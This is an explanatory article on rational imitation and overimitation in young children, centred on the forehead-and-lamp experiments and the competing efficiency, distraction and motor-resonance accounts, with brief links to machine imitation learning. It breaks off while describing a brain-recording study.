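# Rational imitation and overimitation in children: how learners tell means from ends

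## Means, ends and conventions in a demonstration

Rational imitation and overimitation are two patterns in how young children copy adults. Psychologists study them because they bear on a problem in all learning by observation. A demonstration shows a sequence of movements, but not which movements were necessary for the result or what the person was trying to achieve. The same problem arises when engineers train a machine on recordings of human behaviour.

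Suppose a child watches a man wipe his hands on a towel, tap the lid of a jar twice and unscrew it. The tap could be a necessary means, since a knock sometimes frees a stuck lid. It could also be a habit, a custom in his family, who would think it careless not to tap, or something he does because he likes the sound. Similarly, he might wipe his hands to improve his grip, to follow a kitchen rule about cleanliness, out of habit, or because he enjoys the feeling. Even the unscrewing is a means only if he wants the jar open. If he is teaching a toddler to twist, the twisting is the goal, and he may screw the lid straight back on. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, also mention error and lack of experience with the object, alongside habit, as reasons why a demonstrator may act inefficiently.

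Experiments on how children deal with such ambiguity have produced two results that are hard to reconcile. Infants of 14 months who watch an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead mostly copy the odd action if her hands were free, but mostly do not if she was holding a blanket around herself with them. Children of three and four who watch an adult get a treat out of a transparent box tend to copy even the steps that visibly do nothing, while chimpanzees leave those steps out. The infants' pattern is called rational imitation and the older children's is called overimitation. *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, describes both.

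Infants seem to copy selectively, while older children, who know far more about boxes and lids, puzzlingly seem to copy indiscriminately. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* reports that such faithful copying appears between 18 months and three years and keeps increasing through childhood and into adulthood. A difference between the actions explains part of the conflict. Pressing the forehead against the lamp is an unusual way to switch it on, but it works, whereas the extra steps on the box accomplish nothing. Hoehl and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of action for this reason. But they also cite evidence that children who copy more of one kind tend to copy more of the other, so the two findings probably share some underlying basis.

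### Terms

The demonstrator is the person whose action the learner watches. An end is what an action is for, and a means is anything the demonstrator does for the sake of something else. A convention is a way of doing something that a group treats as correct, whether or not it has a physical effect. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, mention clinking glasses before drinking and bowing in greeting. Neither has a mechanical purpose, but a visitor would still be wrong to leave it out. These categories can overlap. Someone may follow a convention as a means of pleasing a relative and later come to value it for itself.

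Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, suggests a rough test for whether a step is a means, which is to ask whether we would expect the action when the goal does not require it. Pulling the cork from a wine bottle is a means of getting at the wine, and nobody expects to see it done when the bottle is empty or all the glasses are already full. To apply the test to the jar, we could hand the man one with a loose lid. If he taps it anyway, the tap was probably not meant to loosen anything. He might still be tapping out of habit, convention or pleasure, and telling these apart takes different observations, such as whether he taps when alone or corrects a child who forgets to. A learner who has seen only one demonstration has none of this evidence.

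Imitation means copying the demonstrator's actions, while emulation means achieving the same result by any means. If a demonstrator taps a jar and twists it open, a child who taps and twists is imitating, and one who opens it with a rubber grip is emulating. Rational imitation is copying an unusual means only when no visible constraint, such as occupied hands, explains why the demonstrator used it. The name implies that the child reasons about which means made sense, but researchers dispute that explanation.

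A useless step, which the psychological literature calls "causally irrelevant", is a demonstrated action with no physical effect on the result. Overimitation is copying steps that the learner can see are unnecessary. Hoehl and colleagues concede that the word is misleading, since these children add nothing of their own and copy very exactly. They also insist that the step be visibly useless. A child who copies a tap on an ordinary jar, where a metal lid hides the seal, is not overimitating in their sense, because for all she can tell the tap helps. Communicative cues are signals, such as eye contact or calling the child's name, by which an adult marks a demonstration as intended for the child. If the adult catches the child's eye just before tapping the jar, she has some reason to think that the tap is part of the lesson.

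### The principle of rational action

The idea that infants might copy selectively grew out of experiments in which they only watched. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, repeatedly showed 12-month-olds an animation. As Csibra and Gergely (1998) describe it in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed two new events. In one, the small circle made the same jump with nothing in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

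Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. They looked longer at the old jump than at the straight line, even though the straight line was new, which suggests they had not simply stored the movement. A control condition used the same two test events, but in the repeated animation the rectangle stood behind the small circle, so the jump had never served any purpose. Infants in that condition looked about equally at both events, according to Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016). The movements on the screen were nearly the same in the two conditions, so a taste for jumping or a dislike of straight lines does not easily explain the result. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) report in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that later experimenters have repeated the main finding with people and puppets instead of shapes, and with both live and recorded displays.

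The principle of rational action is the expectation that an agent takes the most efficient means to its goal that the situation allows. For Csibra and Gergely, a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that goal within the constraints of reality. The goal of reaching a place can therefore explain a jump over a barrier, but not a jump over empty space. The principle links the action, the goal and the constraints, so anyone who knows two of them can estimate the third. In the 1995 study, infants knew the goal and the new layout, and expected a new action.

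Infants can also infer a goal they have never seen anyone reach. In another animation that Csibra describes, a large ball followed a small one. The small ball slipped through a gap between two barriers that was too narrow for the large ball, which went around. After the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer when the large ball still took the detour than when it went straight through. The detour made sense as part of a chase only while the gap was too narrow, and the infants had never seen the large ball catch anything.

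It is less certain how much this shows about infants' understanding of other minds. In their 1995 paper, Csibra, Gergely and their colleagues credited infants with attributing intentions. Three years later, Csibra and Gergely argued for a more modest account, in which the infant relates the jump to the barrier and to the place where the circle ends up, and need not suppose that the circle wants or believes anything. They admitted that their data could not rule out the richer reading. They also pointed out that the modest account fails when someone acts on a false belief. If the man taps because he wrongly thinks the lid is stuck, an observer can make sense of the tap only by considering what he thinks.

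The principle gives little guidance about useless steps. Gandhi and colleagues note that when an agent moves inefficiently from the start, infants form no expectation about what it will do next. An observer who sees a man tap a loose lid can conclude that tapping is not a good way to open the jar, but there are several possible explanations for the tap. The man may face a constraint the observer can't see, want something besides an open jar, or just be clumsy. Adults often conclude that he wants something else. In *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, Bas and Mascaro (2023) cite evidence that when a movement serves no outside purpose well, adults assume that the movement itself was the goal.

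Bas and Mascaro also found that infants make a social inference from an inefficient action when a second agent repeats it. Their 15-month-olds watched one character take a winding path that was the shortest available and another take an equally winding path when a much shorter one was open. A third character followed both. Afterwards the infants looked longer when this follower approached the efficient character (about 21 seconds) than when it approached the inefficient one (14 seconds), as if they had expected it to side with the inefficient one. When the third character had only watched, the pattern reversed. The infants probably reasoned that two agents might take the same shortest route because of the walls, but would take the same pointless detour only if one had influenced the other or they shared knowledge. The study was small, with 16 infants in each condition, and Bas and Mascaro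 acknowledge that the infants may have responded to the path's unpredictability rather than its inefficiency. Still, it suggests how a useless step could come to look like a convention very early in life.

### Inferring goals by machine

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) expressed the principle of rational action as a computation. Planning means working out efficient actions for a given goal, and an observer can reverse the process by inferring which goal would make the observed actions roughly efficient. Because many goals fit the same behaviour, the answer depends heavily on which goals the observer thought likely beforehand.

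Inverse reinforcement learning methods do something similar in machines. They try to recover the reward function that explains the demonstrator's behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions by how much an agent values them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains that once the machine has this function, it can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find its own way of scoring well, which may be better than the demonstrator's.

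In behavioural cloning, a machine learns to reproduce a demonstrator's actions directly, without inferring the demonstrator's goal. A machine trained this way can come to rely on anything that accompanied an action in the recordings, whether or not it prompted the demonstrator to act.

Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, propose matching behavioural cloning with imitation and inverse reinforcement learning with emulation. In the jar example, this match holds only if the inferred reward covers the open jar and nothing else. The cloned machine then wipes, taps and twists, while the machine that inferred the reward only twists the lid. If that machine instead infers from the same demonstration that the man values the tapping, it will tap too, and its behaviour will look just like the clone's.

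### What the learner believes and what the learner does

When a child copies a man who taps a jar lid before opening it, she may believe that the tap loosens the lid. She may also know that it does nothing and copy it because she likes the man or thinks that is how people open jars. Similarly, a child who thinks the tap is useful may skip it because she is hungry. Researchers therefore need to find out both what a learner believes about a step and what the learner then chooses to do. A count of copied steps measures only the choices, and much of the disagreement over overimitation comes from inferring beliefs from that count.

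Marsh and colleagues measured both whether children copy useless steps and how silly they think those steps are. They gave five simple tasks with familiar objects to 94 children aged five to eight. In one task, the demonstrator unclipped a box, tapped the top twice with her index finger, took off the lid and lifted out a toy duck. An experimenter then asked the child to get the duck out as quickly as possible and said nothing about how. Across the five tasks, 62 per cent of the children performed a useless step at least once. On the duck box, they copied the tap in 70 per cent of trials after a live demonstration and in 31 per cent after a video. Afterwards the children watched two steps from each task again, one useful and one useless, and rated each on a five-point scale that ran from a smartly dressed man (sensible) to a clown (silly). On average they rated the tap 2.2 points sillier than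 a useful step from the same task.

If children copied the tap because they thought it necessary, those who copied should have rated it more sensible than those who did not. They rated it slightly less sensible, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. So a mistaken belief about how the box works is a poor explanation of the copying for children of this age and objects this simple. The ratings have two weaknesses. Children gave them after handling the box, so some may have discovered only then that the tap did nothing, and to a six-year-old "silly" can mean funny-looking as easily as unnecessary. Marsh and colleagues also leave open the possibility that children under five copy because they do misjudge what causes what.

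A child may also copy a step without having formed any view of it. Schleihauf and Hoehl argue that children often copy quickly, without asking what each step is for, and deliberate only when something prompts them to. In their study, five-year-olds copied useless steps on a box that was transparent throughout, then copied fewer after a second adult showed them the direct way to the reward. The second demonstration may have corrected a belief or supplied a missing one, or it may have left the children's beliefs unchanged and shown them that they were free to skip the extra steps.

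## The forehead-and-lamp experiment and the inference it was taken to show

The forehead touch began as a test of memory. In the 1980s, a common estimate was that infants could not copy a new action days after seeing it until they were 18 to 24 months old. *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay* (Meltzoff, 1988) tested 14-month-olds, and the test needed an action that no infant would produce by accident. An experimenter leaned forward from the waist and touched his forehead to a translucent orange panel on top of a low wooden box, and a bulb inside lit the panel up. He did this three times in 20 seconds while the infant watched from a parent's lap, too far away to touch the box. Each infant also saw five ordinary actions with other toys, such as shaking a plastic egg.

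A week later the infants came back and had 20 seconds with each toy. Eight of the twelve who had seen the forehead touch copied it. None of the 24 infants in two control groups touched the panel with their foreheads. Half of them had never seen the box. The other half had watched the experimenter hold it by the sides and light it with a foot switch, so they knew that it could glow.

Meltzoff scored the test generously. He counted infants who strained towards the panel but missed by up to about ten centimetres, because some infants in bulky clothes had tried and failed to reach it in his pilot studies. He also disconnected the light for the test so that it could not prompt anyone. The infants who copied did so after 3.2 seconds on average, which suggests that they remembered the act rather than stumbling on it by chance. He did not report whether they also touched the panel with their hands,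 which was irrelevant to a test of memory but matters for understanding what the infants thought the forehead was for. An infant who uses only her head may think that is how to work the box, while one who also uses her hand evidently knows another way.

### The blanket

In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király pointed out that Meltzoff's result was hard to reconcile with the looking experiments. If one-year-olds acted as efficiently as they seem to expect others to, they should have pressed the panel with a hand. Király, Csibra and Gergely later explained in *Beyond rational imitation* that bending down to the panel takes more effort to produce the same effect.

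The three researchers suspected that the infants had noticed something about the demonstrator's hands, and they repeated Meltzoff's test with a change. The adult pretended to be cold and wrapped a blanket around herself. For one group of 14-month-olds, she held it closed with both hands while she lit the box with her forehead. For the other group, her hands lay free on the table. In a filmed guide to the method from JoVE, a publisher of laboratory protocols, the adult also acts cold and uses the blanket when her hands are free, so both conditions include the blanket and differ in what she does with her hands.

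A week later, the researchers gave the infants the box and recorded what they did with it for 20 seconds. When the adult's hands had been free, 9 of 13 infants (69 per cent) used their foreheads. When she had been holding the blanket, 3 of 14 did (21 per cent). The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small. If one fewer infant in the first group and one more in the second had used their foreheads, the difference would not have reached the usual threshold.

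Later experiments make it less likely that the result was a fluke, though they do not all agree. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, which attributes the pattern to what infants attend to, reports almost the same split, 10 of 14 against 4 of 14. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no significant difference in two studies with a total of 63 children.

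The 2002 experiment compared different infants, so it could not show that any single infant adjusts to the demonstrator's situation. Gellén and Buttelmann (2017), in *Fourteen-month-olds adapt their imitative behavior in light of a model’s constraints*, tested this with 82 infants, using a design first used with chimpanzees. Each infant watched a woman perform two odd actions, pressing a box with her forehead and sitting on a box to make it work. Her hands were free for one action and occupied for the other, and the experimenters varied which action she performed with free hands. The infants were more likely to copy the action she had performed with free hands.

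### Every infant also used a hand

All the infants in the 2002 experiment touched the lamp with a hand at some point, whichever demonstration they had seen. According to Király and colleagues, they usually used the hand first. The 69 per cent who used the forehead were therefore adding it to the hand action rather than choosing it over the hand.

Gergely and his colleagues thought the hand touches came from a fairly automatic process. The infant remembers that contact made the light come on, and this memory triggers her most familiar way of making contact. This is emulation as the term is used here. The researchers still had to explain why infants then touched the lamp with their heads, and why they did so much less often after the demonstration with the blanket.

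They attributed the following reasoning to the infants. The woman wants the light on. Her hands are free, so she could easily have used one, but she used her head instead. Since people take efficient means to their goals, the head must offer some advantage that the hand does not. The infant also has free hands and a lamp to light, so she tries her head too. When the woman is holding a blanket, she cannot easily use her hands. Her head is the best means she has left, so her using it does not suggest that it has any advantage over a hand. The infant has no blanket to hold, so she can use her hand.

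This reasoning requires the infant to distinguish the woman's situation from her own. An infant who considered only that her own hands were free would find the head touch equally odd in both conditions, and one who copied whatever was sensible for the woman would use her head after the blanket demonstration. Neither would produce the pattern the experimenters found.

### What the head might offer

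The argument's weak point is the word "advantage". In the original account, it means an advantage in lighting the lamp. Perhaps the panel responds better to a forehead, or is unpleasant to touch with the fingers. On this reading, the infant copies the adult because she wants the best method and trusts that the adult knows it.

But the head touch, like the tap on the jar lid, might also be a convention or an end in itself, in which case knowing how lamps work would not explain it. Gellén and Buttelmann describe another interpretation, in which infants recognise that the woman chose to use her head for a reason but cannot tell what it was, and copy her, perhaps to find out.

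The order of the infants' actions, hand before head, is evidence against the idea that they used their heads purely for a mechanical advantage. An infant who has just lit the lamp with her hand does not need her forehead to do it. She could still suspect that her head works better, or enjoy repeating a funny movement. When the light does not come on, as in Meltzoff's test with the disconnected panel, the hand's failure might even be a reason to try the head.

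Király and colleagues later interpreted the head touch as something closer to a convention. In their view, infants in both conditions learn what the lamp does and that touching it makes it work. Those who see the adult's hands free also learn a rule that one ought to touch it with the head. This explains why these infants press the lamp with a hand, the easiest way to make contact, and then touch it with the head to follow the rule. The explanation also depends on the adult addressing the infant during the demonstration, because infants are supposed to take communicative cues as a sign that there is something to learn.

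They also objected that the 2002 explanation, which two of them had helped to write, might fit any result. The researchers had counted it as evidence that infants judge efficiency when infants did not copy the head touch, but also when they did, reasoning that those infants must have assumed it had a hidden advantage.

The objection is fair for the head touches in the hands-free group. If all 13 infants in that group had used only their hands, the researchers could have said that the infants had sensibly chosen the easier means. The objection applies less to the comparison between the groups, because the account predicts more copying when the demonstrator had an easy alternative. More copying when the blanket occupied the demonstrator's hands would have counted against the account.

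### The inference as inverse planning

Inverse planning can make the reasoning more exact. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used it to build a program that judges how plausible an animated agent's behaviour is, on tasks modelled on infant experiments. The program assumes that agents usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones. For a single choice, the assumption amounts to this:

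P(action | goal, situation) ∝ exp(β × (value − cost))

Value is what the action is worth to the agent, and cost is the effort it takes in the situation. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so an action's probability is the expression for that action divided by the sum of the same expression over every available action. The number β is the agent's efficiency. When β is zero, the agent acts at random, and as β grows, it picks the best action more reliably. In the program's simple grid worlds, only the cost of reaching the goal varies. For the lamp, value must vary too, because the observer is trying to work out whether the head touch is worth something that a hand touch is not. The blanket raises the cost of using a hand.

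The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the explanation from the action. She multiplies how likely each explanation seemed beforehand by how likely the action would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose an infant starts out thinking there is a 0.1 probability that using the head matters in some way.

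| Demonstrator's hands | Chance of a head touch if the head matters | Chance if it does not | Belief afterwards that the head matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Occupied | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

If the woman's hands are free, the weight for "the head matters" is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the weight for "it does not" is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The total is 0.108, so the belief that the head matters rises from 0.1 to 0.09 / 0.108, or about 0.83. If her hands are occupied, she would almost certainly use her head whether or not it matters, so seeing her do it leaves the belief at 0.1.

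The chances for free hands follow from the formula if β is 1 and the only options are head and hand. A chance of 0.02 means the head touch is about 3.9 units worse than the hand touch once value and cost are combined, and a chance of 0.9 means it is about 2.2 units better. An infant who thinks the head matters therefore gives it roughly 6.1 units of extra value. If the same extra value were applied strictly to the blanket case, the chance of a head touch would rise slightly above 0.95. But because no chance can exceed 1, the belief that the head matters could not rise above about 0.105.

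If the infant's initial belief is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same demonstration with free hands raises it only to 0.31. The result also depends on how sensible the infant thinks the woman is. If the infant thinks the woman might use her head 30 per cent of the time for no reason, a belief of 0.1 rises only to 0.25. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program accounts for this by estimating each agent's efficiency from its earlier behaviour. A learner who has just met the demonstrator has to guess her efficiency.

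The calculation also shows why the demonstration leaves "advantage" so vague. If the initial 0.1 is split equally between a hidden physical benefit and a convention, and each makes a head touch with free hands 90 per cent likely, the probability of each rises from 0.05 to about 0.42. The infant becomes much more confident that the head touch has some purpose but learns nothing about which. To tell the two explanations apart, she needs other evidence, such as what happens when she presses the lamp with her hand. If it lights up just as well, a physical benefit becomes less likely but a convention does not.

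A belief of 0.83 explains why a child bends over the lamp only if we also assume either that the benefit is available to anyone who uses the lamp or that the child wants to do things the way the woman does.

### Twelve-month-olds and nine-month-olds

If the inference is general, infants should also make it in tasks that don't involve a lamp or a forehead. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* with a toy dog and a cardboard house. An adult walked the dog up a path to the front door, paused, nudged it forward twice, drew it back and made it leap down the chimney. The door was shut for half of the 32 infants and open for the other half, but the adult moved the dog the same way in both cases. Each time, the adult pointed out whether the door was open or shut. The door was always open when the infants took their turn, after which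 they saw the demonstration again and had a second turn.

Of the 16 infants who had seen the open door, 13 (81 per cent) put the dog down the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of the 16 (44 per cent) who had seen the closed door. The infants did not have to bend down or balance to copy the action, so an explanation based on the posture needed for a head touch does not easily apply.

This evidence is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. The analysis left out another 15 infants who were fussy or inattentive. Schwier and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.03. A two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.07. Almost all of the difference came from the second turn. By then the infants had seen two demonstrations and had handled the dog themselves, so the experiment does not show that one viewing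 is enough at this age.

The late appearance of the difference still helps to distinguish two of the readings. Gellén and Buttelmann worked out how a second demonstration should affect copying under each. If infants copy because they think the odd means works better, those who have since found that the ordinary means works fine should copy the odd one less the next time. If they copy because the adult seems to have chosen the odd means deliberately, they should copy it more, since she has now passed up the ordinary means twice. With the dog and the house, the gap between the groups grew on the second turn, which fits the deliberate-choice reading better.

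Most infants in both groups also used the door, and those who used both routes in one turn always used the door first. This closely parallels the lamp experiment, but a hidden physical advantage is less plausible here. A child who has just put the dog into the house through the door can see that it is inside, so when she then sends it down the chimney, she must want something besides getting it in, such as doing it the adult's way or enjoying the leap.

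A further experiment suggests that 12-month-olds do not treat every constraint alike. In 2009 Norbert Zmyj, Moritz Daum and Gisa Aschersleben showed 9- and 12-month-olds videos of a person lighting a lamp with her head. Her hands were free, holding a blanket around herself, or tied to the table. An extra group saw her use a hand. The 12-month-olds copied the head touch more after seeing free hands than after seeing tied ones, but the blanket made no reliable difference. Near misses were counted as head touches, but they do not explain the pattern. Counting only real contact would have removed the head touches of seven 12-month-olds, who were spread almost evenly over the three conditions. Heimann and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that infants of this age seem to need a very obvious sign that the person has no choice.

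This makes sense if holding a blanket looks like a choice. A woman holding one could let go for a moment to press the lamp with her hand, whereas a woman tied to a table could not. If the infant thinks letting go would be no trouble, the blanket is no different from free hands, and in the illustrative example her belief that the head matters still rises to 0.83. If she thinks it would be a nuisance, so that a woman with no special reason would use her head 30 per cent of the time and a woman with one 95 per cent of the time, the belief rises only to 0.26. Fourteen-month-olds may respond to the blanket because they better understand why somebody who is cold would keep hold of it. The 2002 demonstration was also live, which might have made the woman's situation easier to understand than on a screen.

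The nine-month-olds copied about equally in all three conditions. Yet in some experiments, infants as young as six and a half months have looked longer at inefficient movements, so infants may expect efficiency well before they use that expectation to decide what to copy. Schwier and colleagues suggest that infants might instead look longer merely because detours are unusual. People and animals seldom take roundabout routes, so a detour could surprise an infant who has not considered why anyone would choose it.

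## Do infants judge efficiency, or only attend and move differently?

If a detour can surprise an infant merely because detours are rare, the lamp experiment may have a similarly simple explanation. A woman clutching a blanket can do less than a woman with free hands, but she also looks odd and bends down to the lamp without her hands to steady her. Two groups of researchers have proposed rival explanations, one based on how she looks and the other on how she bends. Neither explanation requires the infant to consider whether the woman could have used her hands.

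### The blanket as a distraction

In the 2002 experiment, the blanket covered the woman's whole upper body only when her hands were occupied. Miriam Beisert and her colleagues argued in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* that this outfit distracts infants from the head touch, so they take in less of it and copy it less. They tested 58 infants in two new conditions and the two original ones, where they again found that more infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free (10 of 14) than when they were occupied (4 of 14).

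In the first, the woman wrapped herself in the blanket about six minutes before the demonstration. She then played ball with the infant without using her hands, kicking the ball and later relying on the parent's help. By the time she lit the lamp, the infant was used to the blanket, but the woman's hands were still occupied. If infants judge efficiency, they should have copied her as rarely as in the original blanket condition, but 11 of 15 used their heads.

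In the second, the woman's hands were free, but a box with a red smiley face stood on either side of her. Of the 15 infants, 8 copied the head touch, a rate between the two original ones and not reliably different from either. Beisert and colleagues found a significant trend when they ranked the conditions in the order free hands, smileys, blanket. But the first and last conditions already differ, so a trend would probably appear whatever the rate in the smiley condition. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the 15 infants who had got used to the blanket.

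A defender of the efficiency account could reply that those infants had just watched the woman play a game without her hands. They may have decided that not using her hands was part of the game, or forgotten that she was holding the blanket because she was cold. In either case, the head touch would again look like a choice to them. The experiment does not rule out this explanation, though it is one made to fit the result.

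Eye-tracking offers a more direct test, because a distracting blanket ought to change where infants look. *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction* (Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues, 2017) reports no sign of this. *Why do infants imitate selectively?* (Langeloh, 2019) reviews that study with two others and notes that 14-month-olds and adults looked at the woman's head or torso for similar lengths of time whether her hands were free or occupied. Király and colleagues also found that infants who later copied the head touch had watched the demonstrator for an average of 34.4 seconds, compared with 34.1 seconds for those who did not. Equal looking does not prove equal attention, since an infant can look at a head while taking in little of what it does. But these results do rule out the simplest version of the distraction account, in which infants miss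 the head touch because they are staring at the blanket.

### Hands on the table

Harold Bekkering, one of the three researchers behind the 2002 experiment, had joined its critics by 2011. That year he, Markus Paulus and two colleagues proposed that seeing an action automatically activates the observer's own way of performing it, a process they call motor resonance. It works only for actions the observer can perform. A 14-month-old who bends down to a lamp on a table has to rest her hands beside it to avoid toppling. The woman with free hands rests hers there too, so her posture matches the infant's, while the woman in the blanket has no such support. If the lamp then lights up, the infant associates the activated movement with the lamp, without needing to reason about what else the woman might have done.

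In the original experiment, when the woman's hands were free, they were also on the table. Paulus and his colleagues separated these two factors with three new demonstrations, which Heimann and colleagues describe. In one, the woman held her hands in the air as she bent down. In another, she kept each hand on a ball on the table. In the third, a large button held the blanket closed while her hands hung free beneath it. Infants copied her most when her hands were on the table, either free as in the original demonstration or on the balls. They seldom copied her when her hands were in the air or under the buttoned blanket.

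At first sight, the efficiency account gets all three results wrong. The head touch should have looked like a choice when the woman's hands were free in the air, and a necessity when they were holding balls. The result with the balls is the easiest to explain, since she could simply have let go of one, and an infant who realised this would treat her as unconstrained. The result with raised hands is harder to explain, because her hands were free and in plain view. An infant might take the raised hands as a sign that she must not use them, but nothing in the result shows this.

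Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, focused on the button. The woman had shown that she could use her hands before the head touch, for example by moving her chair, but infants may not have connected this with the head touch itself, when her hands were hidden. They may also not know what a button does, particularly on a blanket. To such an infant, the buttoned blanket would look much like the original one, and the efficiency account would also predict little copying.

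Buttelmann and Zmyj's reply is less persuasive on another of Paulus's conditions. The woman pressed the lamp with her hand and nothing happened, then lit it with her head while wearing the buttoned blanket. Infants looking for the best means should then use their own heads, but fewer did so than after the ordinary demonstration with free hands. Buttelmann and Zmyj object that the efficiency account makes no clear prediction in this condition, because the woman and the infant face the same constraint. But if pressing the lamp works with the head and not the hand, the head is the efficient means for the infant too. They also point out that the lamp was off when the infants got it, so those who tried a hand first may have thought it was broken. That is possible, although infants who remembered the demonstration would have expected their hands to fail.

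Paulus and his colleagues also showed infants a head touch that produced no light, and few copied it. In a study by Király and colleagues, the woman stopped two centimetres short of the lamp, and 1 infant in 14 copied her. Motor resonance predicts these results because there is no light to associate with the movement. An account based on goals also predicts them, because an infant who sees no result cannot tell what the movement was meant to achieve.

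A later experiment by Paulus put the lamp where infants could reach it with their heads without leaning on their hands. If motor resonance explains the copying, posture should then stop mattering, and copying did not differ between the conditions. This is the strongest single piece of evidence for motor resonance, because the efficiency account does not explain why moving the lamp should remove the difference.

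Other results count against motor resonance. First, the infants who had got used to the blanket copied a woman whose posture they could not have matched. Second, Norbert Zmyj and his colleagues tested 12-month-olds in 2009, and Langeloh gives the copying rates as 75 per cent after free hands, 50 per cent after the blanket and 25 per cent when the woman's hands were tied to the table. Motor resonance predicts about the same rate for free and tied hands, because both rest on the table. Third, posture played no part in the experiment with the toy dog and the chimney.

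Király and colleagues also looked at how infants touched the lamp. Of the 28 who copied in their first experiment, only three used the forehead first. Ten began with the mouth, four with the nose and three with a cheek, while the other eight brought their heads close without making contact. If seeing the woman had triggered the matching movement, more infants should have used the forehead first. They seem instead to have remembered something like "head to lamp", although infants with poor neck control might also aim for the forehead and miss.

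### Two experiments that complicate the picture

Gellén and Buttelmann showed each infant both free and occupied hands, so chance differences between groups cannot explain their result. In the first 20 seconds, infants copied the odd action in about 19 per cent of trials after seeing free hands and 8 per cent after seeing occupied ones. In the sitting task, where the woman sat on a box, an empty cardboard carton occupied her hands. It did not cover her upper body as the blanket did, and there was no table to lean on. Copying did not differ between this task and the head touch, so neither rival explanation easily accounts for the whole result.

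The difference came almost entirely from infants whose first task involved a light. They copied in 22.5 per cent of trials when the model's hands had been free and 5 per cent when they had been occupied. For infants who started with a sound, the figures were 13 and 12 per cent. Gellén and Buttelmann suggest that a sound takes up attention that infants would otherwise give to the action and its circumstances. If so, attention matters a good deal, even in an experiment that mostly favours the efficiency account.

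Each infant saw each action demonstrated twice and had a turn after each demonstration. The accounts predict different changes from the first turn to the second. If the blanket distracts infants, they should copy more on the second turn when the demonstrator's hands are occupied, because they have had time to get used to the blanket. Motor resonance predicts no change in either condition. The deliberate-choice reading predicts more copying on the second turn when the demonstrator's hands are free, as it did for the toy dog. Gellén and Buttelmann report that copying increased with free hands and, over the full response period, with occupied hands too. They call the result mixed.

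The figures do not justify even that much. When infants met free hands in the second half of the session, copying over the full period went from 16.7 to 17.2 per cent. The paper reports this as a significant rise, but a change that small cannot be significant with 27 infants. The test probably detected that the infants who copied the first time were mostly those who copied the second time, not that copying increased. The second trials therefore do little to separate the accounts.

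Heimann and colleagues found no selectivity. They tested 30 children of about 16 months in a laboratory and 33 of about 13 months at home or in day care. The children remembered the head touch, since 29 of the 63 copied it after a delay, while only 2 of 41 children who had not seen it touched the lamp with their heads. But 46 per cent copied it whether the demonstrator's hands were visible (12 of 26) or covered by a blanket (17 of 37).

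Heimann and colleagues take this as evidence against rational imitation, but it counts equally against the other two accounts. The blanket could distract the children and the demonstrator's hands were not on the table, so both accounts predict less copying. The efficiency account may even explain the result better than they do, because the demonstrator did not shiver or say she was cold, so the children had no obvious reason to think she needed to hold the blanket. But Paulus and his colleagues also left out the shivering, and they still found a difference between free and occupied hands.

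### Could infants reason this way at all?

Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, also challenges the efficiency account. To judge that the woman could have used her hands, an infant must understand what another person can and cannot do, relate the woman's body to its own, and think about an action that did not happen. Paulus argues that one-year-olds can do none of these. In one experiment he cites, children had to choose a helper by pointing, for instance a tall or a short person to fetch something from a high cupboard. Two-and-a-half-year-olds found such choices difficult. Paulus reasons that if they struggle to see that a short person can't reach a shelf, a 14-month-old is unlikely to work out what a blanket prevents the woman from doing.

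The comparison is not quite fair, because choosing a helper means comparing two people and imagining how each would manage a task that neither has started. The lamp experiment involves only one woman, and the constraint is in front of the infant. Infants in the looking experiments also seem to take a barrier into account without comparing anybody's abilities, though Paulus interprets those experiments differently as well. His argument shows that supporters of the efficiency account need to explain how so young a child could reason this way, and perhaps that the reasoning is simpler than its name suggests.

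Brain recordings give some support to the idea that infants have expectations about the head touch. Langeloh, Buttelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Mu Power in Response to Unusual Actions*, measured a brain rhythm that weakens when people move or watch others move. They obtained usable recordings from 42 infants aged 12 to 14 months and excluded 77 others, mostly for fussing or moving too much. The infants saw a short video of someone whose hands were free or taped to a table, then a still picture of that person pressing a lamp or a sound box with a hand or the head.

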